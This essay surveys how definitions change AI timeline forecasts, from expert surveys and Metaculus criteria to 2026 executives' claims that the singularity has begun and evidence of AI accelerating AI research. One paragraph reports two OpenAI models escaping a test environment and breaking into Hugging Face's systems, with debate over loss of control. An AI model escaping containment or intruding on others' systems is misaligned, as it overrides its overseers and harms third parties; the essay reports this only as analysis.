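Even when the definition stays the same, the form of the question changes the date. Grace and colleagues asked half of their respondents for the year in which an event would reach a given probability, and the other half for the probability that it would happen by a given year. For high-level machine intelligence, the first group's answers put the 50% point 17 years away, and the second group's put it 34 years away. The 2047 date combines both groups' answers.

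Turning the answers into a single date also takes judgement. Analysts first fit a smooth curve to each person's few answers and then combine the curves, and there are several reasonable ways to do each step (Adamczewski 2024, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*).

On the other hand, some changes in wording seem not to move the date when they should. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the report on the 2016 survey, used the strict phrase "every task". *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a separate survey from late 2019 that required only "every or almost every task" that humans can currently do. The second standard is easier to meet, since a machine could fail at a few tasks and still qualify. Yet the 50% dates were nearly the same, 2061 and 2060. The samples were different, so this isn't a clean experiment, but it suggests that many respondents answer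 from a general idea of human-level AI and don't read the definition very closely.

If so, a survey date mostly reflects when researchers expect something they would call human-level AI. It is weaker evidence about when the exact event in the definition will happen.

The wording matters as much for what comes after human-level AI. In 2023 Grace and colleagues put three questions about an intelligence explosion:

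- How likely is it to be broadly correct that, once AI does nearly all research and development, a feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years? The median answer was "even chance", meaning 41–60%.
- How likely is a dramatic acceleration of technology worldwide within two years of high-level machine intelligence? The median was 20%, rising to 80% within thirty years.
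- How likely is AI that is vastly better than humans at all professions within two years? The median was 10%, rising to 60% within thirty years.

The questions aren't equivalent, so the answers don't contradict each other. But a journalist could fairly report from the same survey either that researchers consider an intelligence explosion about as likely as not, or that they see a 10% chance of superintelligence soon after human-level AI. The median answer to the third question is closer to Chalmers's "within decades" than to Vinge's month or two.

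### A share of paid work

A survey can instead specify how much work AI has to take over. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, defined transformative AI as AI that significantly transforms society by replacing humans in at least 50% of economically useful work. This definition is close to Karnofsky's labour condition. It sets a numerical threshold, unlike the three levels that Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone proposed the same year.

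In the summer of 2018, researchers recruited people at three AI conferences, one of them devoted to human-level AI, and 164 completed the survey. Respondents estimated when AI could do a given percentage of "human tasks", meaning all the distinct tasks people were then paid to do, at least as well as a typical human. The questions didn't mention transformative AI or AGI. Some allowed a collection of specialised systems, while others required a single broadly capable one.

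| Share of tasks | Kind of AI | Median answer for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Specialised systems together | 10 years (2028) |
| 90% | Specialised systems together | 25 years (2043) |
| 90% | One broad system | 32.5 years (about 2050) |
| 99% | Specialised systems together | 50 years (2068) |
| 99% | One broad system | 50 years (2068) |

Raising the threshold from half of all tasks to nearly all of them moved the forecast date forty years later. Requiring a single system added seven or eight years at the 90% threshold and none at the 99% threshold, perhaps because respondents thought that anything able to do 99% of human work would have to be general.

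The dates in the table also depend on how the researchers summarised the answers. For a single system able to do 99% of tasks, the median answer was 50 years, but the mean was 106 because a few people gave enormous numbers. Combining everyone's probability curves gave 56 years. A newspaper could therefore have reported 2068, 2074 or 2124 from the same answers. At least 15 respondents gave answers that Gruetzemacher and his colleagues took to mean "never", which a mean can't include.

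These forecasts are eight years old and provide little evidence of what experts think now, but they show that a percentage is less definite than it looks. The median respondent believed that AI could already do 21.5% of human tasks in 2018, though nobody had counted the tasks. The survey gave each distinct task the same weight, regardless of how many people did it or what they earned, so a rare kind of engraving would count as much as driving a truck. But the definition was about a share of economically useful work, and AI could do half of the tasks while accounting for much less than half of that work.

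### Metaculus's lists of tests

Metaculus, a website that collects and combines forecasts from the public, avoids such percentages by listing specific tests. One of its questions is when a company or laboratory will first build, test and publicly announce a "weakly general" AI system. A single system has to do four things:

- Pass a Turing test of the kind that would have won the silver prize in the Loebner contest, a former annual competition for chatbots.
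- Score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, which are sentences with a pronoun that readers can interpret only by using common sense. In "the cup would not fit in the box because it was too wide", "it" means the cup, but if "wide" becomes "narrow", "it" means the box.
- Reach the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam. It must work from images of the pages and have had fewer than ten SAT papers in its training data.
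- Learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from what appears on the screen, and explore all 24 rooms after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

A second question, about the "first general AI system", has harder conditions:

- Pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges try to expose the machine and everyone can send text, images and audio.
- Assemble a detailed scale model of a Ferrari racing car, or something equivalent, from instructions written for people, once somebody has connected it to suitable robotic hardware.
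- Average at least 90% on a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, with no subject below 75%.
- Solve at least 90% of a set of programming problems of the standard that companies use in job interviews, with one attempt at each.

Both questions require a unified system, one that can, for example, explain its reasoning on an exam question. This requirement is meant to exclude a bundle of separate programs.

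In late July 2026, the combined forecasts on Metaculus's list of AGI questions were 23 August 2028 for the weakly general system, from about 1,800 forecasters, and October 2032 for the first general system, from about 1,900. Grace and colleagues report that Metaculus's median forecast for general AI moved from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025. Sarma and colleagues describe a longer shift, from about fifty years away to about five, even for questions with a robotics condition.

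These dates are much earlier than those in the surveys, but the forecasts don't have to conflict. A system could pass all four of the harder tests and still be unable to run a restaurant kitchen or nurse a patient. It would then settle Metaculus's question without being high-level machine intelligence, so 2032 and the researchers' 2042 could both be about right.

### How precise criteria go wrong

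Unlike definitions such as "surpasses human intelligence", Metaculus's conditions specify an event, measures and thresholds, and the site's staff judge whether the conditions have been met. This precision also creates problems.

The Loebner contest last took place in 2019, so nobody can win its silver prize now. Somebody has to decide which other experiments are of the same type, which is the kind of judgement the condition was supposed to remove. The San Diego experiment that GPT-4.5 passed is an obvious candidate, but people who disagree about how long or how hostile the conversations should be will disagree about whether it counts.

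A system can have the ability and still fail the condition. Well before July 2026, AI had performed at gold-medal level in mathematical olympiads, which are far harder than the SAT. But a model trained on much of the public internet has very probably been trained on more than ten SAT papers. The limit was meant to stop a machine from memorising the exam, but it now excludes machines that could pass without doing so. A flawed answer key could also exclude a capable system. If more than a quarter of the official answers in one of the 57 subjects were wrong, a system that answered every question correctly would score below 75% and fail.

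The question also requires that somebody has tested and announced the system, which can delay the date. AI companies have little commercial reason to make their best system play an old Atari game for 100 hours or build a model Ferrari. A capable system could therefore exist for a year or two before anyone ran the full set of tests, and the official date would depend partly on how much people wanted to settle the question.

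Conversely, a system can pass a test without having the ability the test was meant to measure. Language models learned to answer Winograd schemas well from patterns in text, although the questions had seemed to require common sense, and the models still made elementary mistakes elsewhere. Sarma and colleagues report that leading tests often stop being informative within two years of release because the best systems score near the maximum. Researchers have also found questions from many widely used tests in training data, so high scores on those tests may partly reflect memorization.

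All of these problems come from using tests as substitutes for what people care about. When Metaculus's users wrote the conditions in the early 2020s, passing all the tests seemed to require general intelligence. Someone who mainly wants to know whether AI will be able to replace most office workers by late 2032 still has to estimate how passing the tests relates to that ability. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a system passes by then, a 60% chance that AI can replace the workers if one has passed, and a 20% chance that it can if none has. The overall chance that AI can replace them is then 40%. The 50% answers a precise question, but the other two figures are guesses about a vague one.

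A forecaster can make a question more relevant by adding conditions, such as a test of office work. But each added condition can disappear, leak into training data or never be tested, and all of them must be met before the question resolves.

### A vote on whether AGI exists

The Forecasting Research Institute leaves the decision to a future vote. It regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and others, as well as a group of superforecasters. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), most of these superforecasters ranked in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. Others earned the title on a public forecasting site.

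In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panellists how likely it was that, before 2100, more than half of them would agree that AGI exists. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI here as a commercially available system that meets two criteria. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks, with human performance fixed at its 2025 level. It must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

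The median expert gave an 80% chance that such a majority would exist before 2100. Assuming it would, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

The 2050 date assumes that the vote goes in favour at some point this century. News reports can easily drop that condition and say "experts expect AGI by 2050", which is too early. Without the condition, the experts' figures imply a chance of only about 40% by 2050 (half of 80%). The chance reaches 50% when the conditional probability is 62.5%, which is in about 2057 if one draws a straight line between 2050 and 2065. These estimates are rough because the medians of separate answers don't combine exactly.

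A panel vote can't be discontinued as the Loebner contest was, and nobody can train a model on it. Panellists can use evidence that nobody had thought of in 2026, and they can ignore a high score if the system is useless in practice. If a future system does every part of a lawyer's job but fails an exam because of a faulty answer key, the panellists can still decide that it qualifies.

However, the panellists are forecasting an opinion, which may not match the facts. Members might be slow to admit that a machine can do their own work, or quick to be impressed by one. Membership could also change over several decades. A majority rule makes the date sensitive to the people in the middle. If 48% of the panel agree in 2035 that AGI exists, and 52% agree in 2036, the official date is 2036, though almost nothing has changed.

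It is also easy to misreport a forecast of a vote. In a different question, about scenarios for 2030, the institute asked panellists what share of the panel would choose each scenario. A comment on *Introducing LEAP*, a forum post about the panel, notes that the institute revised its report after a critic objected that it had presented the answers as ordinary probabilities. According to the revised text, the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will say that the world most resembles the "rapid" scenario. This isn't a 23% chance of rapid progress. If every panellist were certain that exactly 23% of the panel would choose that scenario, the average answer would be 23%, but the chance of a majority choosing it would be zero. The AGI question avoids this problem because it asks for the probability of a majority.

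A vote also doesn't remove the need for a definition. In a footnote, the institute describes the same question as being about when AI first outperforms the best humans on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, whereas the main text sets the standard at the 90th percentile. The system must also be commercially available, so one that a company kept to itself would not count, however capable, and people worried about an intelligence explosion inside a single laboratory would need a different question.

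A looser definition gives much earlier dates. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports Cybernews's October online poll of 103 researchers, which defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained human, including tasks outside its original training. In the poll, 22.3% thought AGI already existed, and 43.7% expected it within five years. Doing "a wide range of tasks" is clearly much easier than doing 90% of the tasks in every office occupation, but the definition isn't the only difference, because the poll was also small and reached different people.

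The institute's panellists also forecast how important AI would be, using the Technological Richter Scale, which the statistician Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their effect on society. Electricity is at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. On average, experts gave a 35% chance that AI would reach level 9 or 10 by 2040. Their median answers on AGI imply a chance of only about 20% by 2039. The comparison is loose because it mixes averages with medians, but it suggests that many experts think AI could matter as much as agriculture without first meeting the institute's definition of AGI. The 2050 date may therefore be a poor guide to when transformative AI will arrive.

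These dates may be too late. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. In the institute's own survey, for example, the median expert put the longest programming task that an AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026 at 3.4 hours. METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey had closed in May. Such short-term errors make it more likely that a forecast for 2050 is too late, but they don't show by how much, since the remaining obstacles could be of a different kind.

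A forecaster can link the two methods. The institute could ask its panellists how likely they would be to agree that AGI exists if a system passed all of Metaculus's harder tests. If they said 90%, the tests would be a good substitute for their judgement, and if they said 30%, readers would know not to rely on the 2032 date.

### Less than 1% by 2043

A demanding definition can also make an event look very unlikely. In 2023 Open Philanthropy ran an essay contest on whether people would develop AGI by 2043. It defined AGI roughly as AI that developers can train quickly and affordably to do nearly every economically or strategically valuable task at about human cost or less. The judges gave probabilities from about 10% to 45%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, estimated 0.4%.

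They reached this figure by dividing the path into ten steps, estimating the chance of each one if all the earlier ones had succeeded, and multiplying:

| Step, by 2043 | Chance, given the earlier steps | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody invents the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AI learns new work faster than people do | 40% | 24% |
| Doing a person's work costs under $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
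| Cheap, good robots exist in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.74% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% | 0.67% |
| War doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% | 0.42% |
| A severe depression doesn't derail it | 95% | 0.40% |

The definition is the reason for including the steps about cost, robots and mass production. Someone asking only whether AI will be able to learn any mental work, at any price and in any quantity, could leave them out. With the same estimates, the remaining steps multiply to about 9%, more than twenty times the product of all the steps. This figure is approximate, because removing a step can change the probabilities of later ones.

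Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also made the definition stricter than its wording. Open Philanthropy had asked what AI can be trained to do, but Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took this to mean that such systems must be working at scale by 2043. They reasoned that the contest was about threats to humanity's survival, and that some of these threats come from AI doing a great deal of ordinary work, which requires scale. They acknowledged that other threats, such as a superintelligence designing a deadly virus, would need neither low cost nor large numbers, but assumed that the judges were worried about the first kind. A reader worried about the second kind would need a different estimate from their 0.4%.

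The multiplication is valid because the chance that several things all happen equals the chance of the first, times the chance of the second given the first, and so on. The method fails if the forecaster estimates the chance of each later step without taking into account that the earlier ones succeeded. Suppose AI is equally likely to be an easy problem or a hard one, and each of ten steps has a 90% chance of success if it is easy and a 20% chance if it is hard. Before anyone knows which it is, every step looks 55% likely, and raising 55% to the tenth power gives about 0.25%. The true chance of completing all ten is about 17%, because success at the early steps is strong evidence that the problem is easy, which makes the later steps much more likely.

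Allyn-Feuer and Sanders concede that a framework with ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds", and say that they adjusted each figure to assume the earlier steps had succeeded. Some of their adjustments lower the result, because they think governments would be more likely to regulate AI, and countries more likely to fight, if AGI were close, which seems plausible.

The adjustment is harder to judge for chips and power. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give only a 16% chance that AI could do a person's work for under $25 an hour, mainly because they estimate that computers in 2023 were about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than brains and expect at most a hundredfold improvement. So if the cost does fall that far, it will most likely be because AGI needs much less computing than they expect. It would then also need fewer chips, and they write that manufacturing would be easy if the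 need were small. Their 46% chance for the chips and power step may therefore be too low.

The result is also sensitive to small changes in the same direction. Adding ten percentage points to every step's probability, capped at 100%, raises the total from 0.4% to 2.3%. A total of 10% would require an average of about 79% per step, compared with about 58% in the original estimates. The estimates are therefore better evidence that meeting all the conditions is unlikely than that the probability is 0.4%.

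The definition explains only part of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's disagreement with other researchers. High-level machine intelligence, as AI Impacts' surveys define it, also covers every task, including physical ones, at a lower cost than human labour. But it doesn't require mass production, and respondents were told to assume that no disaster would interrupt research. Their forecasts should therefore be compared with only Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's first four steps, whose probabilities multiply to 2.3%. The researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a 10% chance by 2027 and 50% by 2047, which implies around 40% by 2043. The remaining difference is more than fifteenfold and has little to do with wording. Much of it probably comes from the 16% that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assign to the cost step, a claim about chips and algorithms that people can check as prices fall.

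## The claims of 2026 that the singularity has begun

In 2026 several technology executives announced that the singularity had already begun, although most forecasters still place human-level AI in the future. The executives used the word in different ways, and most did not define it.

### Who said what

Most of the dates below come from *AI singularity explained* (Shivam), an article in the Indian newspaper Business Standard, and *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026), a feature in Fortune.

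| Date in 2026 | Speaker | Claim | Definition reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Elon Musk, head of Tesla and SpaceX | "We have entered the singularity" | None |
| 23 March | Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia | AGI has in effect arrived | Did not claim a singularity |
| 20 May | Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind | Humanity is "in the foothills of the singularity" | None, though he called current AI agents a dress rehearsal |
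| 22 July | Musk | "We are in the Singularity" | None |
| 25 July | Sam Altman, head of OpenAI | "We are now, like, in the singularity" | None |
| August | Patrick and John Collison, founders of the payments company Stripe | The world entered the singularity on 1 January | None; they called the term "fuzzy and perhaps overworked" |
| October | Jack Clark, co-founder of Anthropic | "The singularity is here" | AI speeds up science until people struggle to keep up |
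| 22 November | Musk | Superintelligence has undeniably arrived, so "welcome to the singularity" | None |

Huang thinks AGI has more or less arrived, but The Week reports that he dismissed talk of the singularity as "made up". This is awkward for anyone who defines the singularity as the creation of AGI, as the opening line of the Transpolitica chapter does, because his claim about AGI in March would then mean that the singularity had happened.

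The Collisons gave an exact date but no test for it. Stripe told Kahn that it had seen unusual growth in several of its figures since January. At least twice as many companies were incorporating through its service for founders, sign-ups were up 50% on the year before, and the median new customer was earning 50% more than the previous year's customers had at the same stage. These are large changes, but they cover only one firm's customers. Kahn also cites a Nasdaq Economic Institute analysis that found one-person firms had increased by 20% since 2025, while the formation of larger firms stayed roughly flat. If AI lets people start a business without hiring anyone, the number of firms can rise much faster than their output.

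Clark came closest to a definition. Kahn reports that Clark quoted Vinge as describing the moment when AI accelerates science to a pace people will struggle to match. In Vinge's essay, greater-than-human intelligence causes the singularity, and faster science is a consequence of it, so Clark's version could come true without Vinge's. Clark's version has arguably come true in mathematics. In October OpenAI published 722 papers by an unreleased model. The papers addressed more than 370 open problems, and some mathematicians expected to spend months or even years working through the proofs. But mathematicians were publishing more than any one of them could read long before AI. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion* (2026), Clark expects science as a whole to speed up "in the coming years", so much of his claim is a forecast.

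After Altman's remark, the cognitive scientist Marcus wrote in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity* that, as far as he knew, none of the executives had defined the term and nobody but him had asked them to. He also pointed out that Musk had made similar statements in 2025 and as far back as 2017. In at least eight of the nine years since 2017, nothing happened that people now regard as the start of the singularity.

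### "The Gentle Singularity"

Altman had also made a more careful version of the claim in June 2025, when he wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that humanity was "past the event horizon" and that "the takeoff has started" (Altman, 2025). His evidence was that researchers were using AI to build better AI. He called this a "larval version of recursive self-improvement" and acknowledged that it was different from an AI system updating its own code without help.

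The essay mixes two of Yudkowsky's schools, event horizon and accelerating change. Altman claimed that humanity had passed the event horizon, but then described what lay beyond it. He expected systems that could produce novel insights in 2026, perhaps useful robots in 2027, and abundant intelligence and energy in the 2030s, when people would still love their families and swim in lakes. He also described progress as "one smooth curve" that always looks vertical ahead and flat behind, which is the accelerating change view.

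Altman's curve is exponential, so no point on it is special and it is hard to say what began in 2025 or 2026. In Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth uses the curve's shape to argue against the executives. He says that people would feel they were at a critical point anywhere on an exponential curve, so the feeling is no evidence that they are at one, and that they will be able to identify the singularity only in hindsight. Seth's conclusion seems to follow more naturally than Altman's from the exponential curve they both accept.

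The claim that a gradual singularity has begun is also difficult to refute. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, points out that on Altman's view every new capability could count as a sign that the transformation has arrived. A long plateau would presumably count against his view, but Altman did not say how long it would have to last.

His individual forecasts are easier to check, and the first one looks correct. In July 2026 Anthropic's Fable 5 model helped produce a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a mathematical problem that had been open for decades, and OpenAI's 722 papers followed in October. The forecast about robots is still unresolved.

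The essay also contains a rough threshold. Altman wrote that the rate of progress would be "quite different" if people could do a decade's worth of research in a year or a month, which would be a speed-up of 10 or 120 times.

### What the critics meant by the word

The critics mostly replied with definitions of their own. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, used recursive self-improvement as the threshold. According to Shivam, who relays several researchers' comments to Business Insider, Russell said he did not believe AI had crossed it and doubted that Altman did either. Altman had said a month earlier that AI could be doing a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research only by March 2028.

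Bostrom used the same standard and saw only the "first stirrings" of self-improvement, because current systems cannot learn continually. This weakness may not matter much for the feedback loop. A model that learned nothing after training could still write the code and design the experiments for its successor, and the successor could do the same for the model after that.

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, said that "rapid progress is not itself the singularity". Shivam treats this as similar to Russell's point. Yampolskiy's statement rules out defining the singularity as faster progress, but does not by itself provide another definition.

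Others took the singularity to mean AI escaping human control. In July two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. James Barrat, an author who has long warned about advanced AI, thought this showed that AI had "slipped from our control", and he was the only person in Shivam's account who agreed with Altman. Marcus considered the same definition and reached the opposite conclusion, arguing that people can still switch AI off and that OpenAI itself had launched the test without its ordinary safeguards. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that escaping control was only part of the singularity. He said AI would also have to set its own goals and be able to sustain itself, neither of which had happened.

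Jackson's second condition, that the AI has goals of its own, avoids a problem with Barrat's. Loss of control can't be enough, because a computer virus can spread beyond its author's control without being intelligent. But goals are harder to observe than break-ins. The economist Ajay Agrawal said that AI systems "do not want anything" and that any purpose they display comes from the people who set their objectives. It is unclear what behaviour would persuade someone with this view that an AI had its own goals.

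Marcus went through several more definitions. People have not merged with computers, as Kurzweil's version requires. Nor did he think that people had lost the ability to look ahead. For Good's ultraintelligent machine, he used a list of ten tasks from a bet he had made 18 months earlier with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage. Live Science names three of them:

- writing a screenplay good enough for an Oscar
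- drafting persuasive legal briefs without inventing any cases
- making scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize.

Marcus judged that AI could do at most two of the ten. His list is more specific than anything the executives offered, although somebody would have to judge what is good enough for an Oscar. It also sets a very high standard, since probably no human could do all ten. That standard suits Good's definition, which is just as demanding, but is less suited to the claim that AI is starting to improve itself, because an AI researcher doesn't need to write screenplays. Marcus made his count before the mathematical results of October and November, but even if one of those counts as a discovery of Nobel standard, his total would rise to three at most.

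He also cited companies that cut staff because of AI and later quietly hired people again. This is some evidence that AI can't yet replace most workers, which is relevant to Karnofsky's labour condition, but none of the main definitions of the singularity depends on whether it can.

Musk's post in November brought a similar dispute. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Two days later Musk wrote that superintelligence had arrived. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) notes that Musk did not say which model he meant or present any specific evidence.

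Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, replied that AI still could not drive a car in all conditions, which most 17-year-olds learn to do in about 20 hours of practice. He added that no robot came close to what an 8-year-old can do without training, and called this "a rather strange kind of superintelligence". NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) quotes one answer to LeCun, that the 17-year-old had already had 17 years of training.

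LeCun's objection works if superintelligence must cover virtually all domains, as in Bostrom's definition, because even a correct proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows superhuman ability in only one domain. The objection is weaker against Good's definition, which is about intellectual activities, because it is debatable whether driving is one. And a machine that could not drive might still make AI research much faster.

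### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Williams (2026) separates three beliefs that many people who work on AI safety hold together. The first is that AI will soon automate most of the work of building better AI, which will speed up progress. The second is that this will quickly produce superintelligence. The third is that superintelligence will transform the world very soon afterwards. AI companies can already test part of the first belief by comparing how fast their models improve now with how fast they improved before.

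Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which is met when AI causes a sustained doubling of the pace of AI progress. Two documents Anthropic published with new models in the autumn of 2026 put the acceleration below that threshold. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives the figures as at least 1.5 times for Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 times for Haiku 5.5.

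METR's report of 5 November, which led the AI Futures Project to bring its forecasts forward, gives a higher figure than Anthropic's, mainly because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released. The report relies mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many tests into one number. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that since October 2025 scores on the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

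METR was confident that the acceleration was not caused by faster growth in the computing power used for training. It guessed that about 80% of the acceleration was due to AI, which affects whether Anthropic's criterion is met. If progress is running at exactly twice its old rate, an 80% share means that Anthropic would have progressed at 1.2 times the old rate without AI. AI has then multiplied the pace by 2/1.2, or about 1.7, which is short of a doubling. With the same share, progress would have to reach about 2.7 times its old rate before AI alone had doubled it, which is still within METR's plausible range of up to 3.

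Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR but did not help write the report, thought the threshold appeared to have been crossed already. Her reading makes sense if a doubling due mostly to AI is enough to cross it. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, promised that the company would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stands against its policy. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up research.

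The estimate also depends on the index. Suppose a company's score rises from 100 to 115 in one year and from 115 to 145 in the next. The rate of progress has doubled, from 15 points a year to 30. If the company had reported the square of the score, the rate would have risen by a factor of 2.4, and if it had reported the logarithm, by only 1.7. All three versions rank the models in the same order. This is Chalmers's problem of scale again, so a threshold of exactly two is meaningful only for a stated index.

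Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR acknowledged other weaknesses. The index measures tasks that are easy to check, so it could exaggerate the real improvement. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. Zvi notes that with only the public models, one could still argue that there had been a single jump and no lasting change in the rate. The case for a lasting change therefore depends on models that outsiders can't test. McCandlish defended Anthropic's decision to withhold much of the evidence, saying that the evidence was commercially sensitive and would help other developers go faster.

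### From more code to faster research

Anthropic and others have published several larger numbers, but these mostly concern how much individuals produce:

| What was measured | Speed-up | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Code per Anthropic developer, second quarter of 2026 | 8 times | Anthropic's internal data |
| Output with the Mythos Preview model, March 2026 | 4 times (median) | Survey of 130 Anthropic employees |
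| Productivity with Anthropic's best internal model, October 2026 | About 12 times | Informal staff polls |
| Speed of work, METR's survey | 3 times (median) | Respondents' own estimates |
| Value of work, same survey | 1.4–2 times (median) | Respondents' own estimates |
| Growth in Anthropic's test scores since October 2025 | 1.9 times | METR's analysis of company data |

The figures are smaller for measures that are closer to what matters. According to The Decoder, Anthropic itself called the eightfold increase in code "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". METR considered the twelvefold figure very weak evidence, because employees had put little effort into their answers and a gain for one person is not the same as a gain for the whole company.

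Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to work out how much faster research would go if the eightfold figure were right. His analysis, which METR (2026) published in July, assumes that researchers spent half their time writing code before they had AI. In the simplest version,

research speed-up = M^β

where *M* is the increase in code and β is the share of time that used to go on coding. With *M* equal to 8 and β equal to 0.5, research goes about 2.8 times as fast. If AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, the answer falls to between 2.3 and 2.7.

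The formula assumes that people can partly substitute code for other work, for example by running many quick experiments instead of thinking hard about one. If every project instead needed fixed amounts of code and thought, even instant coding would only double a researcher's output, along with the amount of code. An eightfold increase in code would then mean that much of the new code was longer or less useful than the old. One reader of the analysis suggested an intermediate explanation, that developers now test more ideas but find good ones about as often as before. Kwa presented the conclusions as his own opinion and said that others at METR disagreed.

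Experiments don't rely on self-reports, but they have had trouble keeping up with AI. In early 2025, METR found that open-source developers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they used AI. METR (2026) estimated that AI cut the time by 18% for developers who returned for a later study and by 4% for new recruits, though both uncertainty ranges include no effect. METR thought AI was probably speeding developers up by late 2025. The true gain could have been much larger, because the experiment may have missed the developers and tasks that AI helped most.

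Respondents to METR's survey estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025, roughly when the first experiment found a slowdown. The two groups were different, so the results don't directly contradict each other, but the discrepancy is a good reason to distrust the higher figures. METR (2026), which published the survey in May, also gave reasons to be sceptical of the size of the estimates.

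Another approach is to measure how much of the research AI does. In its R&D Automation Index, Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research, under human supervision, in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind this estimate. Even if AI did a quarter of the work instantly, research would go only a third faster unless the rest sped up too.

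OpenAI said in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. This claim too relied on the company's own measurements, and people still set the research priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours still needed human intervention. OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. A September paper by more than twenty researchers, covered by the Brazilian magazine Exame, mentions tentative extrapolations in which AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028.

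Single experiments can be much more impressive. In one that Shivam describes, Anthropic gave Claude agents an open-ended problem in AI safety. Two human researchers had closed 23% of the performance gap in about a week, and the agents closed 97%. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and Anthropic concluded that its models were still much worse than people at choosing goals.

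### Whether the acceleration will continue

A twofold acceleration doesn't establish that an intelligence explosion has begun. Jon Crowcroft, a computer scientist at Cambridge, told Live Science that using tools to make better tools is as old as flint, and in computing as old as compilers, the programs that translate code into machine instructions. Compilers helped people write better compilers for decades without an explosion, because *k* in Good's loop was below 1. If AI doubles the pace of research only once, every year from then on will bring two years of progress at the old pace, with no further acceleration.

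The best evidence would be a speed-up that kept growing. Anthropic's estimates rose from 1.5 to 1.7, and METR's was 1.9. This rise is weaker evidence than it appears, because METR had added unreleased models to the data and the confidence interval for its estimate includes all three numbers.

The gaps between new models are an even less reliable guide. Shivam, citing data that Forbes compiled, reports successive gaps of 444, 186 and 73 days between leading Anthropic models. If each gap had stayed at about 40% of the one before, the next would have been 29 days, and Anthropic would have released infinitely many models within the next seven weeks or so. In fact, the gap averaged about 60 days across 2026. Companies can also release models more often without improving them any faster.

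Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises the arguments on both sides. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, doubts that an explosion is near. He argues that OpenAI's data show AI automating only short pieces of research, and that each further gain in capability will add less speed and need far more computing power and money. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas accept that progress has accelerated, but find that each unit of progress has required more research spending than the last. They conclude from an economic model that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

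The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues the opposite, based on AI's progress in mathematics. AI went from failing at four-digit sums in 2023 to solving famous open problems in 2026, and he thinks this happened because computers can check mathematical answers, which gives AI thousands of rounds of practice. AI research can be checked in much the same way, since an experiment shows whether a new method works. He estimates that an automated researcher working day and night at ten times human speed would do about fifty times as much as a person each week.

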